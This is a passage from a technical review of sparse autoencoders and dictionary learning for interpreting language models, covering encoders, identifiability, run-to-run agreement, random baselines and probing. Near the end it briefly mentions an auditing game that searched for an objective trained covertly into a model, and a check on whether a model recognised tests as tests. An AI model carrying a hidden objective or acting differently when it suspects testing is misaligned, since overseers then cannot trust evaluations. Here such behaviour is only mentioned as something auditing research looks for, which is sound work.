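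For the earlier point (2.2, 1.6), with λ = 0.2, the inner products with the atoms are 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6. The first pass halves them and subtracts 0.1, which gives the code (1.0, 0.7, 1.2). The second gives (1.14, 0.57, 1.22). The weight on d₂ keeps falling as the other two atoms account for more of what it explained, and it reaches zero at step 31. The code then settles at (0.875, 0, 1.875). These are the right atoms for d₁ + 2·d₃, but both weights are 0.125 too small because the penalty shrinks them.

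FISTA, a faster version that Beck and Teboulle introduced in 2009, adds momentum. It starts each gradient step from a point slightly past the latest code, in the direction of the last change. In the example, this brings the weight on d₂ to zero at step 13 instead of step 31. Both algorithms approach the same minimum because the problem is convex.

Better codes don't necessarily make latents easier to understand. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on activations from GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 atoms: an ordinary SAE, an SAE whose encoder had an extra hidden layer, and an iterative method with 100 steps per batch. GPT-4o described 500 random latents from each, and a second copy used the descriptions to predict which examples would activate them. The median F1 was about 0.6 for both the ordinary SAE and the iterative method, and 0.83 for the SAE with the extra layer. The iterative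 method had the highest reconstruction error, though it used about half as many atoms per activation as the ordinary SAE. O'Neill and colleagues blame their implementation, which they hadn't optimised for this scale.

The success of the larger encoder is harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues kept their encoder simple because a more powerful one might extract features that the transformer doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues think this is too restrictive, since a transformer's activations are the product of many nonlinear layers. A high F1 on strongly activating examples can't settle the disagreement, because it only measures whether a description fits the latent, not whether the transformer uses it.

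### Choosing one atom at a time

Matching pursuit does not use the penalty. At each step it selects the atom whose inner product with the residual is largest, uses that inner product as the atom's weight, and subtracts the weighted atom from the residual.

For (2.2, 1.6), the algorithm first selects d₃ with a weight of 2.6, which leaves a residual of (0.64, −0.48). It then selects d₁ with a weight of 0.64, which leaves (0, −0.48). The error after two steps is 0.48, even though d₁ + 2·d₃ reconstructs the input exactly. The first weight was too large because it included part of d₁'s contribution, and the algorithm didn't correct it. If each step can only add a positive amount, the algorithm can't reduce the error further, because no atom has a positive inner product with the residual.

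Orthogonal matching pursuit, the greedy method mentioned earlier for k-SVD, also refits all the chosen weights after each selection. The refit projects the activation linearly onto the span of the chosen atoms. After the algorithm selects d₃ and d₁, refitting changes their weights from 2.6 and 0.64 to 2 and 1, and the error drops to zero. After each refit, the residual is perpendicular to every chosen atom, so the algorithm never selects the same atom twice.

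Refitting corrects the weights but not the choice of atoms. The point (1, 1.1) equals d₁ + 1.1·d₂, but its largest inner product is with d₃, so orthogonal matching pursuit selects d₃ and then d₁. It returns 0.175·d₁ + 1.375·d₃, which also reconstructs the point exactly with two atoms. But if the model had written the concepts for d₁ and d₂, this code would be wrong.

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an SAE whose encoder is matching pursuit with a fixed number of steps (MP-SAE). They designed it for hierarchical concepts, expecting a general concept to be perpendicular to its special cases, which may overlap with each other. Suppose "dog" is perpendicular to both "labrador" and "poodle", and these two have an inner product of 0.8. The activation "dog" + "labrador" then has an inner product of 1 with "dog", 1 with "labrador" and 0.8 with "poodle". An encoder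 that scored concepts by these inner products could wrongly activate "poodle". Matching pursuit would select "dog" and "labrador" in either order, leaving a residual of zero.

On synthetic hierarchies of this kind, MP-SAE preserved the overlaps within a level and the separation between levels, while the other SAEs, including one trained with a hierarchical objective, didn't. MP-SAE also lets a user choose the number of atoms after training, since each further step can only reduce the error. In an SAE trained with a fixed k, reconstruction often gets worse when k changes afterward.

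These hierarchies had exactly the structure that MP-SAE assumes. Training also favors absorption in MP-SAE, as it does in other SAEs that limit the number of active latents, because a single atom for "dog and labrador" would save a step.

### Encoder or dictionary

An SAE can fail because its encoder picks the wrong code or because its atoms are wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguished these causes with a test on new combinations of familiar concepts. The simplest version has three concepts, two of which are active at a time. The training data combine concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data combine concepts 1 and 3. A classifier has to decide from the code whether concept 1 has a weight above 0.5. In training, concept 1 never appears without concept 2, so a method can do well by partly tracking concept 2, but this fails on the test data, where concept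 2 is absent.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran larger versions with 50 to 10,000 concepts. When FISTA used the true dictionary, the classifier was right about 97% of the time on new combinations, so the codes were recoverable in principle. With codes from trained SAEs, it did no better than a linear classifier on the activations. They then kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, starting either from zero or from the SAE's own code. Neither version meaningfully improved recovery, because the atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions and no choice of weights could correct for that.

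They also learned dictionaries without an encoder, by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates. This worked well with up to 500 concepts, where the classifier's accuracy on new combinations reached 92%, compared with 83% for the linear classifier. But with 5,000 concepts, the average cosine between learned and true atoms was only about 0.25, so solving for the codes doesn't guarantee a good dictionary either.

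On Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 atoms, the same method reached an average accuracy of 95.8% across eight text-classification tasks, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a linear classifier on the raw activations. The tasks don't hold out any combinations of concepts, so these results show that the method can run on a real model, but not that it solves the problem it was designed for.

The encoder matters when the dictionary is good. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated 768-dimensional synthetic activations from dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 random atoms, with about 60 atoms active at a time. In this space, an exact code over random atoms is unique if it has at most 384 active atoms, so the true codes were well within the limit.

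They paired each learned atom with one true atom so that the total similarity was as high as possible. Dictionary recovery is the average cosine between paired atoms, and code recovery is the average correlation between their weights across many activations. Both are 1 if recovery is perfect. They then held each trained dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder's codes with the result of 50 FISTA steps. These are the scores for ReLU SAEs when all atoms were equally common:

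| Number of atoms | Dictionary recovery | Code recovery with the encoder | Code recovery with FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |

In the first two rows the atoms are nearly perfect, so almost all of the error in the codes comes from the encoder. In the last row the atoms are mostly wrong, and FISTA hardly helps, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues found. A TopK SAE with 3,072 atoms also improved, from 0.862 to 0.947, so the gap isn't only a side effect of the sparsity penalty.

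### Solving for codes during training

Bad codes could also be a cause of bad dictionaries. Training adjusts each atom to fit the activations whose codes use it. If an encoder wrongly gives an atom some weight, the update pulls the atom towards an activation that it shouldn't represent. Choi and colleagues therefore removed the encoder from training. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), repeats these steps:

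1. Run FISTA on each activation in the batch, using the current dictionary.
2. Keep the atoms that FISTA selected and refit their weights without the penalty, while still forbidding negative weights. In the three-atom example, this changes (0.875, 0, 1.875) to (1, 0, 2).
3. Hold the codes fixed and take a gradient step on the dictionary. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on atoms that are active together and point in very similar directions.
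4. Rescale every atom to length 1.

This is close to k-SVD, which also alternates between codes and atoms. The refitting and the similarity penalty were essential for Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Without them, 9,767 of 12,288 atoms died and the reconstructions explained only 69% of the variance. With refitting alone, no atoms died and the explained variance rose to 92%, but 3,191 atoms were near-duplicates of others. The similarity penalty removed the duplicates. Choi and colleagues connect the plain version's failure to the trouble Barin-Pacela and colleagues had with large dictionaries.

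On the synthetic data, ConSDL recovered both atoms and codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings, which combined four dictionary sizes with four levels of inequality in atom frequency. This inequality strongly affected other methods. With 3,072 atoms and the most unequal frequencies, dictionary recovery was 0.33 for the ReLU SAE, 0.75 for TopK and 0.94 for ConSDL.

These data suit ConSDL, though, because every activation is an exact sparse sum and atoms become active independently of one another. The true atoms are also random and therefore nearly perpendicular, so a penalty on similar atoms helps the dictionary match them. In a language model, related concepts such as "bridge" and "Golden Gate Bridge" are often active together and may well have similar directions, in which case the penalty could push their atoms too far apart.

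### Different runs, different dictionaries

Nobody knows the true atoms of a language model, so recovery scores can't be computed, but we can still check whether two training runs give the same result. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. According to Choi and colleagues' summary of the finding, SAEs trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds can learn substantially different dictionaries.

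The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training data, which have nothing to do with how the language model works, so it is risky to treat a latent from a single run as one of the model's own concepts. Latents that differ between runs could still be meaningful, though. If a model has many more concepts than the dictionary has atoms, two runs could find different subsets of those concepts.

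Choi and colleagues measured agreement by applying the recovery scores to pairs of runs instead of comparing a run with the truth. They trained each method with three seeds on two language models, for three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. These are the average scores for code agreement:

| Method | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| TopK SAE | 0.69 | 0.74 |
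| MP-SAE | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| ConSDL | 0.77 | 0.82 |

For dictionary agreement, ConSDL scored 0.85 on Pythia-160M and 0.88 on GPT-2 small, compared with 0.74 and 0.77 for TopK.

The paper's headline result is that ConSDL improves dictionary agreement by 17.6% and code agreement by 35.9% over the average of six SAEs. These figures include two image models, where the gains were larger. On Pythia-160M, ConSDL was only 1.1% better than the best SAE for code agreement and 0.8% worse for dictionary agreement. Its main advantage on language models is that it does well on both measures, while MP-SAE, for example, has high dictionary agreement but much lower code agreement.

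Atoms with only a moderate cosine between them can also respond to very similar contexts. One ConSDL latent for Pythia-160M fires on the ends of sentences. Its atom had cosines of only 0.65 and 0.79 with its counterparts in the other two runs, but all three latents fired most strongly in the same kinds of context. By comparison, the atom of a latent for animal nouns had a cosine of 0.97 with both counterparts.

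ConSDL took nearly 60 times as long as a ReLU SAE to compute codes with 12,288 atoms on Pythia-160M. Using 30 FISTA steps and 5 refitting steps, it took 8.22 microseconds per token on an H100 GPU, compared with 0.14 for the ReLU SAE. Training took about 11 times as long. MP-SAE was even slower at computing codes, at 31 microseconds per token, because it needs a separate step for every atom it selects. These times exclude running the language model, which takes the same time for every method.

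The models had at most about 160 million parameters, and Choi and colleagues don't claim that the gains extend to models with billions. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 had 16 million latents, over a thousand times as many as the largest ConSDL dictionary had.

### What one right answer would require

When two training runs learn different dictionaries, training may not have found the best one, or several may be equally good. A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it except for the order and scale of its atoms. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish the question of whether a dictionary is identifiable from the easier question of whether the codes are identifiable once the dictionary is known.

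For a known dictionary, the coherence condition from the first section is one sufficient condition. Another is the restricted isometry property, which requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most 2k non-zero weights, where δ is some number below 1. Two codes with k atoms each differ on at most 2k atoms. If the codes are different, the condition therefore keeps their reconstructions apart, so no activation can have two exact codes of that length. A small δ also keeps them apart by a wide margin, which matters when reconstruction isn't exact. Random atoms satisfy the condition with high probability if the number of dimensions is at least proportional to k·log(m/k). Our three atoms fail it for k = 2, since the weights (0.6, 0.8, −1) add up to zero.

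Identifying an unknown dictionary also requires varied data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite classical results showing that the dictionary is identifiable if the codes are sparse and diverse enough. Joshi and colleagues (2025) give a more flexible condition on which atoms must occur together.

The three concepts in the compositional test show why it matters which concepts are combined. Suppose their directions are independent and weights can have either sign. Activations that combine concepts 1 and 2 fill one plane, and those that combine concepts 2 and 3 fill another. A dictionary of three atoms can cover both planes with two-atom codes only if the planes share an atom, which must lie on the line where they meet. That line is concept 2's direction, so concept 2 is identifiable. But the atom for concept 1 could be any other direction in the first plane, because every choice gives equally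 short codes. Adding activations that combine concepts 1 and 3 creates a third plane. Each atom must then lie on a line where two of the planes meet, so all three concepts are identifiable.

Language may often lack the necessary combinations because some concepts, such as "labrador", never appear without a more general one. This is also why absorption is possible.

Even an identifiable dictionary may be hard to find. Choi and colleagues cite a guarantee that alternating between updating the codes and updating the dictionary recovers the true atoms, but it requires enough data and a starting point close to those atoms. Real training runs start from random atoms or from data, and neither is guaranteed to be close.

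*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards restricted isometry, to bring practice closer to the theory. In Choi and colleagues' tests across all four models, the resulting SAE had somewhat higher dictionary agreement than TopK (0.77 compared with 0.73) but much lower code agreement (0.43 compared with 0.69). They tested only one penalty strength, so another might do better.

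All these guarantees assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. If some concepts lie on curves, as Bhalla and colleagues found for days and years, there may be no single correct set of atoms to identify.

### Agreement without truth

Two runs that both recover the complete true dictionary must agree, but runs with the same data, loss and training method can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Choi and colleagues measured both agreement and recovery on their synthetic data. Across methods and settings, the correlation between the two was 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. They conclude that agreement is a useful complementary measure but doesn't establish recovery by itself.

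MP-SAE is a clear exception to the pattern for dictionaries. These are its scores in the two settings with the most unequal atom frequencies:

| Number of atoms | Frequencies | Dictionary agreement between runs | Dictionary recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | unequal | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 3,072 | most unequal | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 6,144 | unequal | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 6,144 | most unequal | 0.61 | 0.19 |

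Unrelated random atoms would score roughly 0.1 to 0.15, so MP-SAE had recovered very little of the true dictionary. Yet its runs agreed with one another fairly well. With a real language model, only that agreement would be visible, and these dictionaries would have been rated far too highly. About a quarter of the atoms were near-duplicates, which may explain part of the discrepancy, since Choi and colleagues found elsewhere that duplicates inflate dictionary agreement. Code agreement was 0.12 or lower in all four cases, which made it a better warning sign.

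ConSDL runs of the same size learn similar concepts, but this agreement also doesn't establish how many concepts there are. On Pythia-160M, one ReLU latent for baseball corresponded to seven ConSDL latents for narrower subjects such as team names, pitching and field positions. ConSDL's own latents also split as the dictionary grew. Across the four models, 45% to 55% of the ConSDL latents that were stable between runs at 3,072 atoms had at least two stable counterparts at 12,288, compared with 12% to 37% for ReLU SAEs.

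## Tests against random dictionaries and simple baselines

Training runs can agree on a wrong dictionary, and a wrong dictionary can also look meaningful. Researchers can test a score by computing it for a dictionary that is partly random and so had little chance to learn anything. If the score barely falls, a good score is weak evidence that a trained dictionary contains the model's own concepts. Researchers can also compare an SAE with simpler methods on a practical task, such as detecting a concept or steering a model.

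### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Each dictionary had 73,728 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, with about 160 latents active at a time in the main comparison. They compared ordinary SAEs with three versions in which training could change only some parts:

- With a frozen decoder, the atoms stay at random values and only the encoder learns.
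- With a soft-frozen decoder, each atom starts in a random direction and can move, but its cosine similarity to that direction must stay at 0.8 or above. If a training step takes an atom too far, the method projects it back into this range.
- With a frozen encoder, the rows that compute the scores stay random, and only the thresholds and the atoms learn.

They ran three tests besides reconstruction. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini was given an automatically generated description of a latent and had to pick out the texts that activated it from a set of 100, half of which did. In the probing test, they chose the latent whose average value differed most between examples with and without some concept, then classified new examples using only that latent. Guessing gives 0.5 on these two tests.

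The editing test, RAVEL, copies the values of some latents from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it leaves other facts alone.

These are the averages over three runs for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the highest scores in a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs:

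| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

For interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. This is generous, because the probing figure they quote (0.69) comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure (0.73) from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline did as well as the trained SAE on both. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per version, the remaining comparisons don't establish that the baselines are equal to the trained SAEs.

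Still, the gaps are much smaller than one would expect if these tests measured whether a dictionary had found the right atoms. A frozen decoder, which has learned no atoms, reached 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing in the probing test. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

### How random the baselines were

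The interpretability score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Freezing the atoms leaves the encoder free to learn almost any firing pattern. The first two baselines therefore show that a latent can have a clear description while its atom points in a largely arbitrary direction, but they don't show that readable firing patterns arise without learning. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

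The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its atoms still have room to learn a lot. An atom that starts perpendicular to a concept's direction can turn far enough to have a cosine of 0.6 with it while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its own starting direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any atom being able to reach a given random direction is below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but an atom can be useful without reaching a concept's direction.

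Stricter limits partly address this objection. When each atom had to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, its cosine with a concept perpendicular to that direction could be at most 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, while probing scores fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing scores from 0.728 to 0.681.

The editing scores need a different reference point, about 0.5, because an edit that changes nothing should fail the first part of the test and pass the second. One of the baselines on Llama-3-8B seems to have collapsed during training. It explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. At that layer and at the later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so the test could hardly distinguish a trained dictionary from a useless one. In the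 table above, the trained SAE scored clearly above 0.5, and the frozen decoder exceeded 0.5 by only about a quarter as much. So learning the atoms did matter for editing, though they could stay fairly close to where they started.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each measure.

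### A harder recovery test

The same study tested recovery on synthetic data, where the true atoms are known. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions and activated about 20 of them per data point. SAEs for language models often have at least 32 times as many atoms as dimensions, while earlier synthetic tests typically had only about twice as many. The problem has a unique answer in principle, because in 100 dimensions an exact code over random atoms is unique if it uses at most 50 of them.

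In one experiment, four types of SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct average sparsity. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, counting a direction as recovered if some atom had a cosine above 0.8 with it. JumpReLU and Matryoshka, an SAE with nested groups of latents, did about as badly. These three SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would accept as a reasonable reconstruction. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions.

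In a more realistic version, the rarest directions appeared about once in 300,000 data points and the most common about once in 16. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern for concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

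TopK had the advantage of a well-chosen k, and nobody knows the right value for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another synthetic experiment in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% with k = 20 to 23.4% with k = 50.

The concepts in these data are also independent, unlike those in language, so Korznikov and colleagues ran the same SAEs on a benchmark with correlated concepts. TopK with k = 20 and BatchTopK with k = 100 explained almost the same share of the variance there (0.897 and 0.891), but their average similarity to the true directions was 0.64 and 0.49. We therefore can't use reconstruction to determine which of two dictionaries is closer to the true directions.

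On Gemma, the random baselines did about as well against TopK as against the other SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's better recovery is specific to synthetic data. I don't think this follows. If, as they argue, the tests on real activations can't detect whether an SAE has found the right atoms, TopK could have found many more of them without the results showing it.

### Random weights in the language model

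Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but left the token embeddings intact, and in a third they used the weights that Pythia had before training. They then trained an ordinary TopK SAE on each version.

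The control used the trained model but gave every token a fresh random vector each time it appeared, so the input no longer identified the word. A language model described each latent, then judged whether the tokens marked in texts were ones that activated that latent.

For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and randomised models overlapped across the layers, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomised scores was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

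A random network can produce readable latents because it still treats tokens consistently. Every occurrence of "bridge" starts from the same vector, so an SAE can find a latent that fires on the word. "The word 'bridge'" accurately describes that latent, but the description is about the text rather than anything the model learned. When the control removes this consistency, the scores collapse.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not grow with depth in this way. An average interpretability score misses this difference because a latent for a single word can get a top score. The spread is only a rough measure of abstractness, since it would also be high for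 a latent that fires on many unrelated words.

The similarity may be specific to language, where individual words are already rare and meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from transformers with random weights. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, don't correspond to any single token in the record of a game.

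### Detecting concepts with a few latents

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations. If latents correspond to concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data than one that has to find the right direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a text mentions a living room.

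The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for it. For each task, the SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples. The competing probes were trained on the raw activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. The measure was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

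To test whether SAEs add anything to a researcher's existing tools, the researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. This can happen when a method looks best on the validation data by luck. Including SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. When the researchers corrupted some of the training labels, SAE probes again had no advantage in a direct comparison.

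Probes performed better with less sparse SAEs and with more latents. A short code is easier to read, but it also lost information on these tasks.

SAE probes also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent in a dictionary of 131,072 detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When the test sentences were translated into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. The description "mentions of living rooms" was therefore accurate for the texts used to write it, but not for French text.

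Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why Bricken and colleagues had reported a small advantage for SAE probes in 2024. That work used a single dataset and took each latent's maximum over all tokens of a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. On 60 of their tasks, taking the maximum raised the share on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the competing probes still used only the last token. When they also combined information from the whole text through a simple attention layer, the share dropped to 8.7%. In a post about the project, the researchers write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they looked harder for a strong baseline.

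In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task closer to practical safety work. In their tests, SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples. They said they were giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being because of this and parallel work. Google DeepMind had itself trained and released the SAEs that many of these studies used.

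### Steering, and measures that predict usefulness

An SAE uses different parts to detect a concept and to add it to a model's output. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, concerns the second task. Wu and colleagues created examples by prompting a language model to follow an instruction while including elements of a given concept, if possible without copying the words that define it. They found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Simple differences of average activations also outperformed the SAE version in the language-control benchmark described earlier.

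The results with random dictionaries suggest one reason why readable latents may steer badly. A description based on the texts that activate a latent describes its encoder row, but steering adds its atom. If training can produce a readable latent while leaving its atom in a nearly random direction, a good description doesn't guarantee that adding the atom will have the expected effect.

Such failures raised the question of which SAE to choose for a given purpose. Developers of new SAEs have mostly tried to improve reconstruction at a given level of sparsity. *SAEBench* (2025), by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, adds measures such as probing, RAVEL, absorption, the removal of spurious correlations and the unlearning of knowledge. It found that SAEs with better reconstruction and sparsity do not reliably score better on practical measures. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise warn in *Takeaways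 From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

In the experiments with soft-frozen atoms, these atoms explained clearly less variance than a trained SAE but were at least as good for editing. An engineer who chose between the two by reconstruction would have picked the trained SAE, even though its better reconstruction did not make it better for editing.

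### Better latents and better architectures

One reply is that the comparisons used the wrong latents. In *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and describe latents. This brought SAEs close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. They also report that the latents chosen by the interpretability-based parts of their procedure affected the labelled concept surprisingly strongly, and that high sparsity did not seem crucial for this.

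This is good evidence that the dictionaries contained better steering directions than earlier work had used, but weaker evidence that training an SAE is worthwhile. SAEs are attractive partly because they find latents without labelled examples, and a supervised selection step gives up that advantage. A fair comparison would give the same labels to a method that works directly on the activations, such as a difference of averages.

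Newer architectures could also narrow the gap, since most of these studies used SAEs from 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types released between October 2023 and December 2024, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Probing performance improved slightly with later types, but the trend was not statistically significant under standard conditions and was much smaller than the spread between SAEs. Architectures released since then may do better, but given this result, a developer who claims so should report a practical comparison.

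### Concepts that nobody has labelled

A more fundamental objection is that probes and SAEs have different uses. Training a probe for harmful intent requires knowing in advance that harmful intent is of interest and having examples of it. An SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without being told what to look for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) argues that the negative results all concern tasks where the concept is specified in advance. SAEs may still be powerful for discovering concepts, for instance when an auditor is looking for unexpected properties of a text that bias a model's decisions.

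The distinction is a good one, and a discovery tool also needs less validation. If a latent leads someone to suspect that a dataset contains a certain error, they can check the dataset directly. They can do this even if the latent is partly random or isn't part of the model's own computation.

But latents used for discovery also need to be compared with baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues tried two cases. In one, a latent that fired on full stops separated human texts from ChatGPT texts with an AUC of 0.82. This led the researchers to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a classifier could succeed without learning anything about writing style. They later found that an ordinary logistic regression would have revealed the same flaw, because it responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

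The second case is more favourable to SAEs. A latent that fired on ungrammatical text disagreed with many labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the disputed sentences often did look ungrammatical. Logistic regression also identified such sentences, but when three language models voted on the correct labels, the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled examples. This makes sense because a probe fitted to wrong labels partly learns the errors, while a latent trained without those labels can't. A dictionary also provides many latents to inspect, whereas a probe provides only one direction.

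SAEs have also been useful in audits of models, but simpler methods have done well too. Marks and colleagues showed in 2024 that SAE latents can help identify and remove a classifier's bias, but on a task about gender and occupation, deleting gendered words also works well. In an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, teams looked for an objective that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. SAEs helped find it, but semantic search, which retrieves texts by meaning, was also a good baseline.

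Developers nevertheless use SAEs in real assessments. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the document that reports its safety tests, describes using SAE latents to investigate whether the model internally recognised test scenarios as tests. Candidate features found without labels are helpful for this kind of question, because nobody knows in advance how a model would represent the suspicion that it is being tested. This use shows that Anthropic found the method worthwhile, but not that a simpler method would have missed the result.

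### Four claims that need different evidence

Much of the disagreement comes from treating a success of one kind as evidence for another. In their critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims that a study might make about an SAE:

| Claim | Question |
|---|---|
| Recoverability | Does the method find the true structure, where someone has specified what that is? |
| Semantic interpretability | Does a latent's description correctly predict when it fires or what it does, and exclude similar alternatives? |
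| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the explanation identify computations that the original model uses? |
| Behavioural utility | Does the SAE help with a stated task? |

A latent that fires on positive reviews might be useful for classifying them without affecting the model's own judgement of sentiment. Intervening on it might also steer the model towards positive language by a route that the model doesn't normally use. If a model has two redundant pathways, removing a latent it does use from one of them may change nothing, so a failed intervention doesn't prove that a latent is irrelevant.

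Even when the true atoms are known, how well an SAE recovers them depends on how the data are scaled, a choice unrelated to the SAE's quality. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) built data from 16 random directions in eight dimensions, with two active at a time. They compared SAEs trained on two versions of the data, one of which stretched some dimensions up to 100 times as much as others. Both versions contain the same information, because the stretching can be exactly undone. But the loss is a squared error, so an error of the same size in the original data can count up to 10,000 times as much in one dimension as in another after stretching.

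When the directions were sparse in the unstretched space, training there gave an average recovery of 0.84, compared with 0.50 in the stretched space. When they were sparse in the stretched space, training there gave 0.84, compared with 0.48 in the unstretched space. Nobody knows in which coordinates a language model's concepts are sparse, if they are sparse at all, so the usual practice of training on raw activations assumes that they are sparse in the raw coordinates.

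Utility also depends on details that have little to do with the dictionary, such as the wording of the prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on sentiment in Gemma-2-2B where an intervention improved the F1 score by 37.2 points with one prompt template and by 3.0 with another. The desired effect of a latent can also change with the task. Someone who wants a model to answer in French would strengthen its representation of French, while someone who wants to match documents across languages would remove it.

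In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the concept is known in advance, and giving every method the same labels. To control a model's output, they recommend trying simple directions before using a dictionary. They find the case for an SAE stronger when researchers can reuse one detailed vocabulary across many questions, when the aim is discovery, or when a direct comparison has shown that the SAE uses fewer resources or is more specific.

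## The J-space: projecting activations onto a dictionary of words

An SAE's latents come without names, and a latent can have an accurate description even if its atom points in a nearly random direction. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic built a dictionary differently in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They gave each token in the model's vocabulary one atom, so every atom has a name from the start. They computed each atom from the average effect of activations on the model's output, without training it to reconstruct anything.

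The idea came from global workspace theory in neuroscience, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, including speech. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with a similar function in language models, starting with the representations that a model can put into words. They take no position on whether this involves subjective experience.

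### From causal effects to atoms

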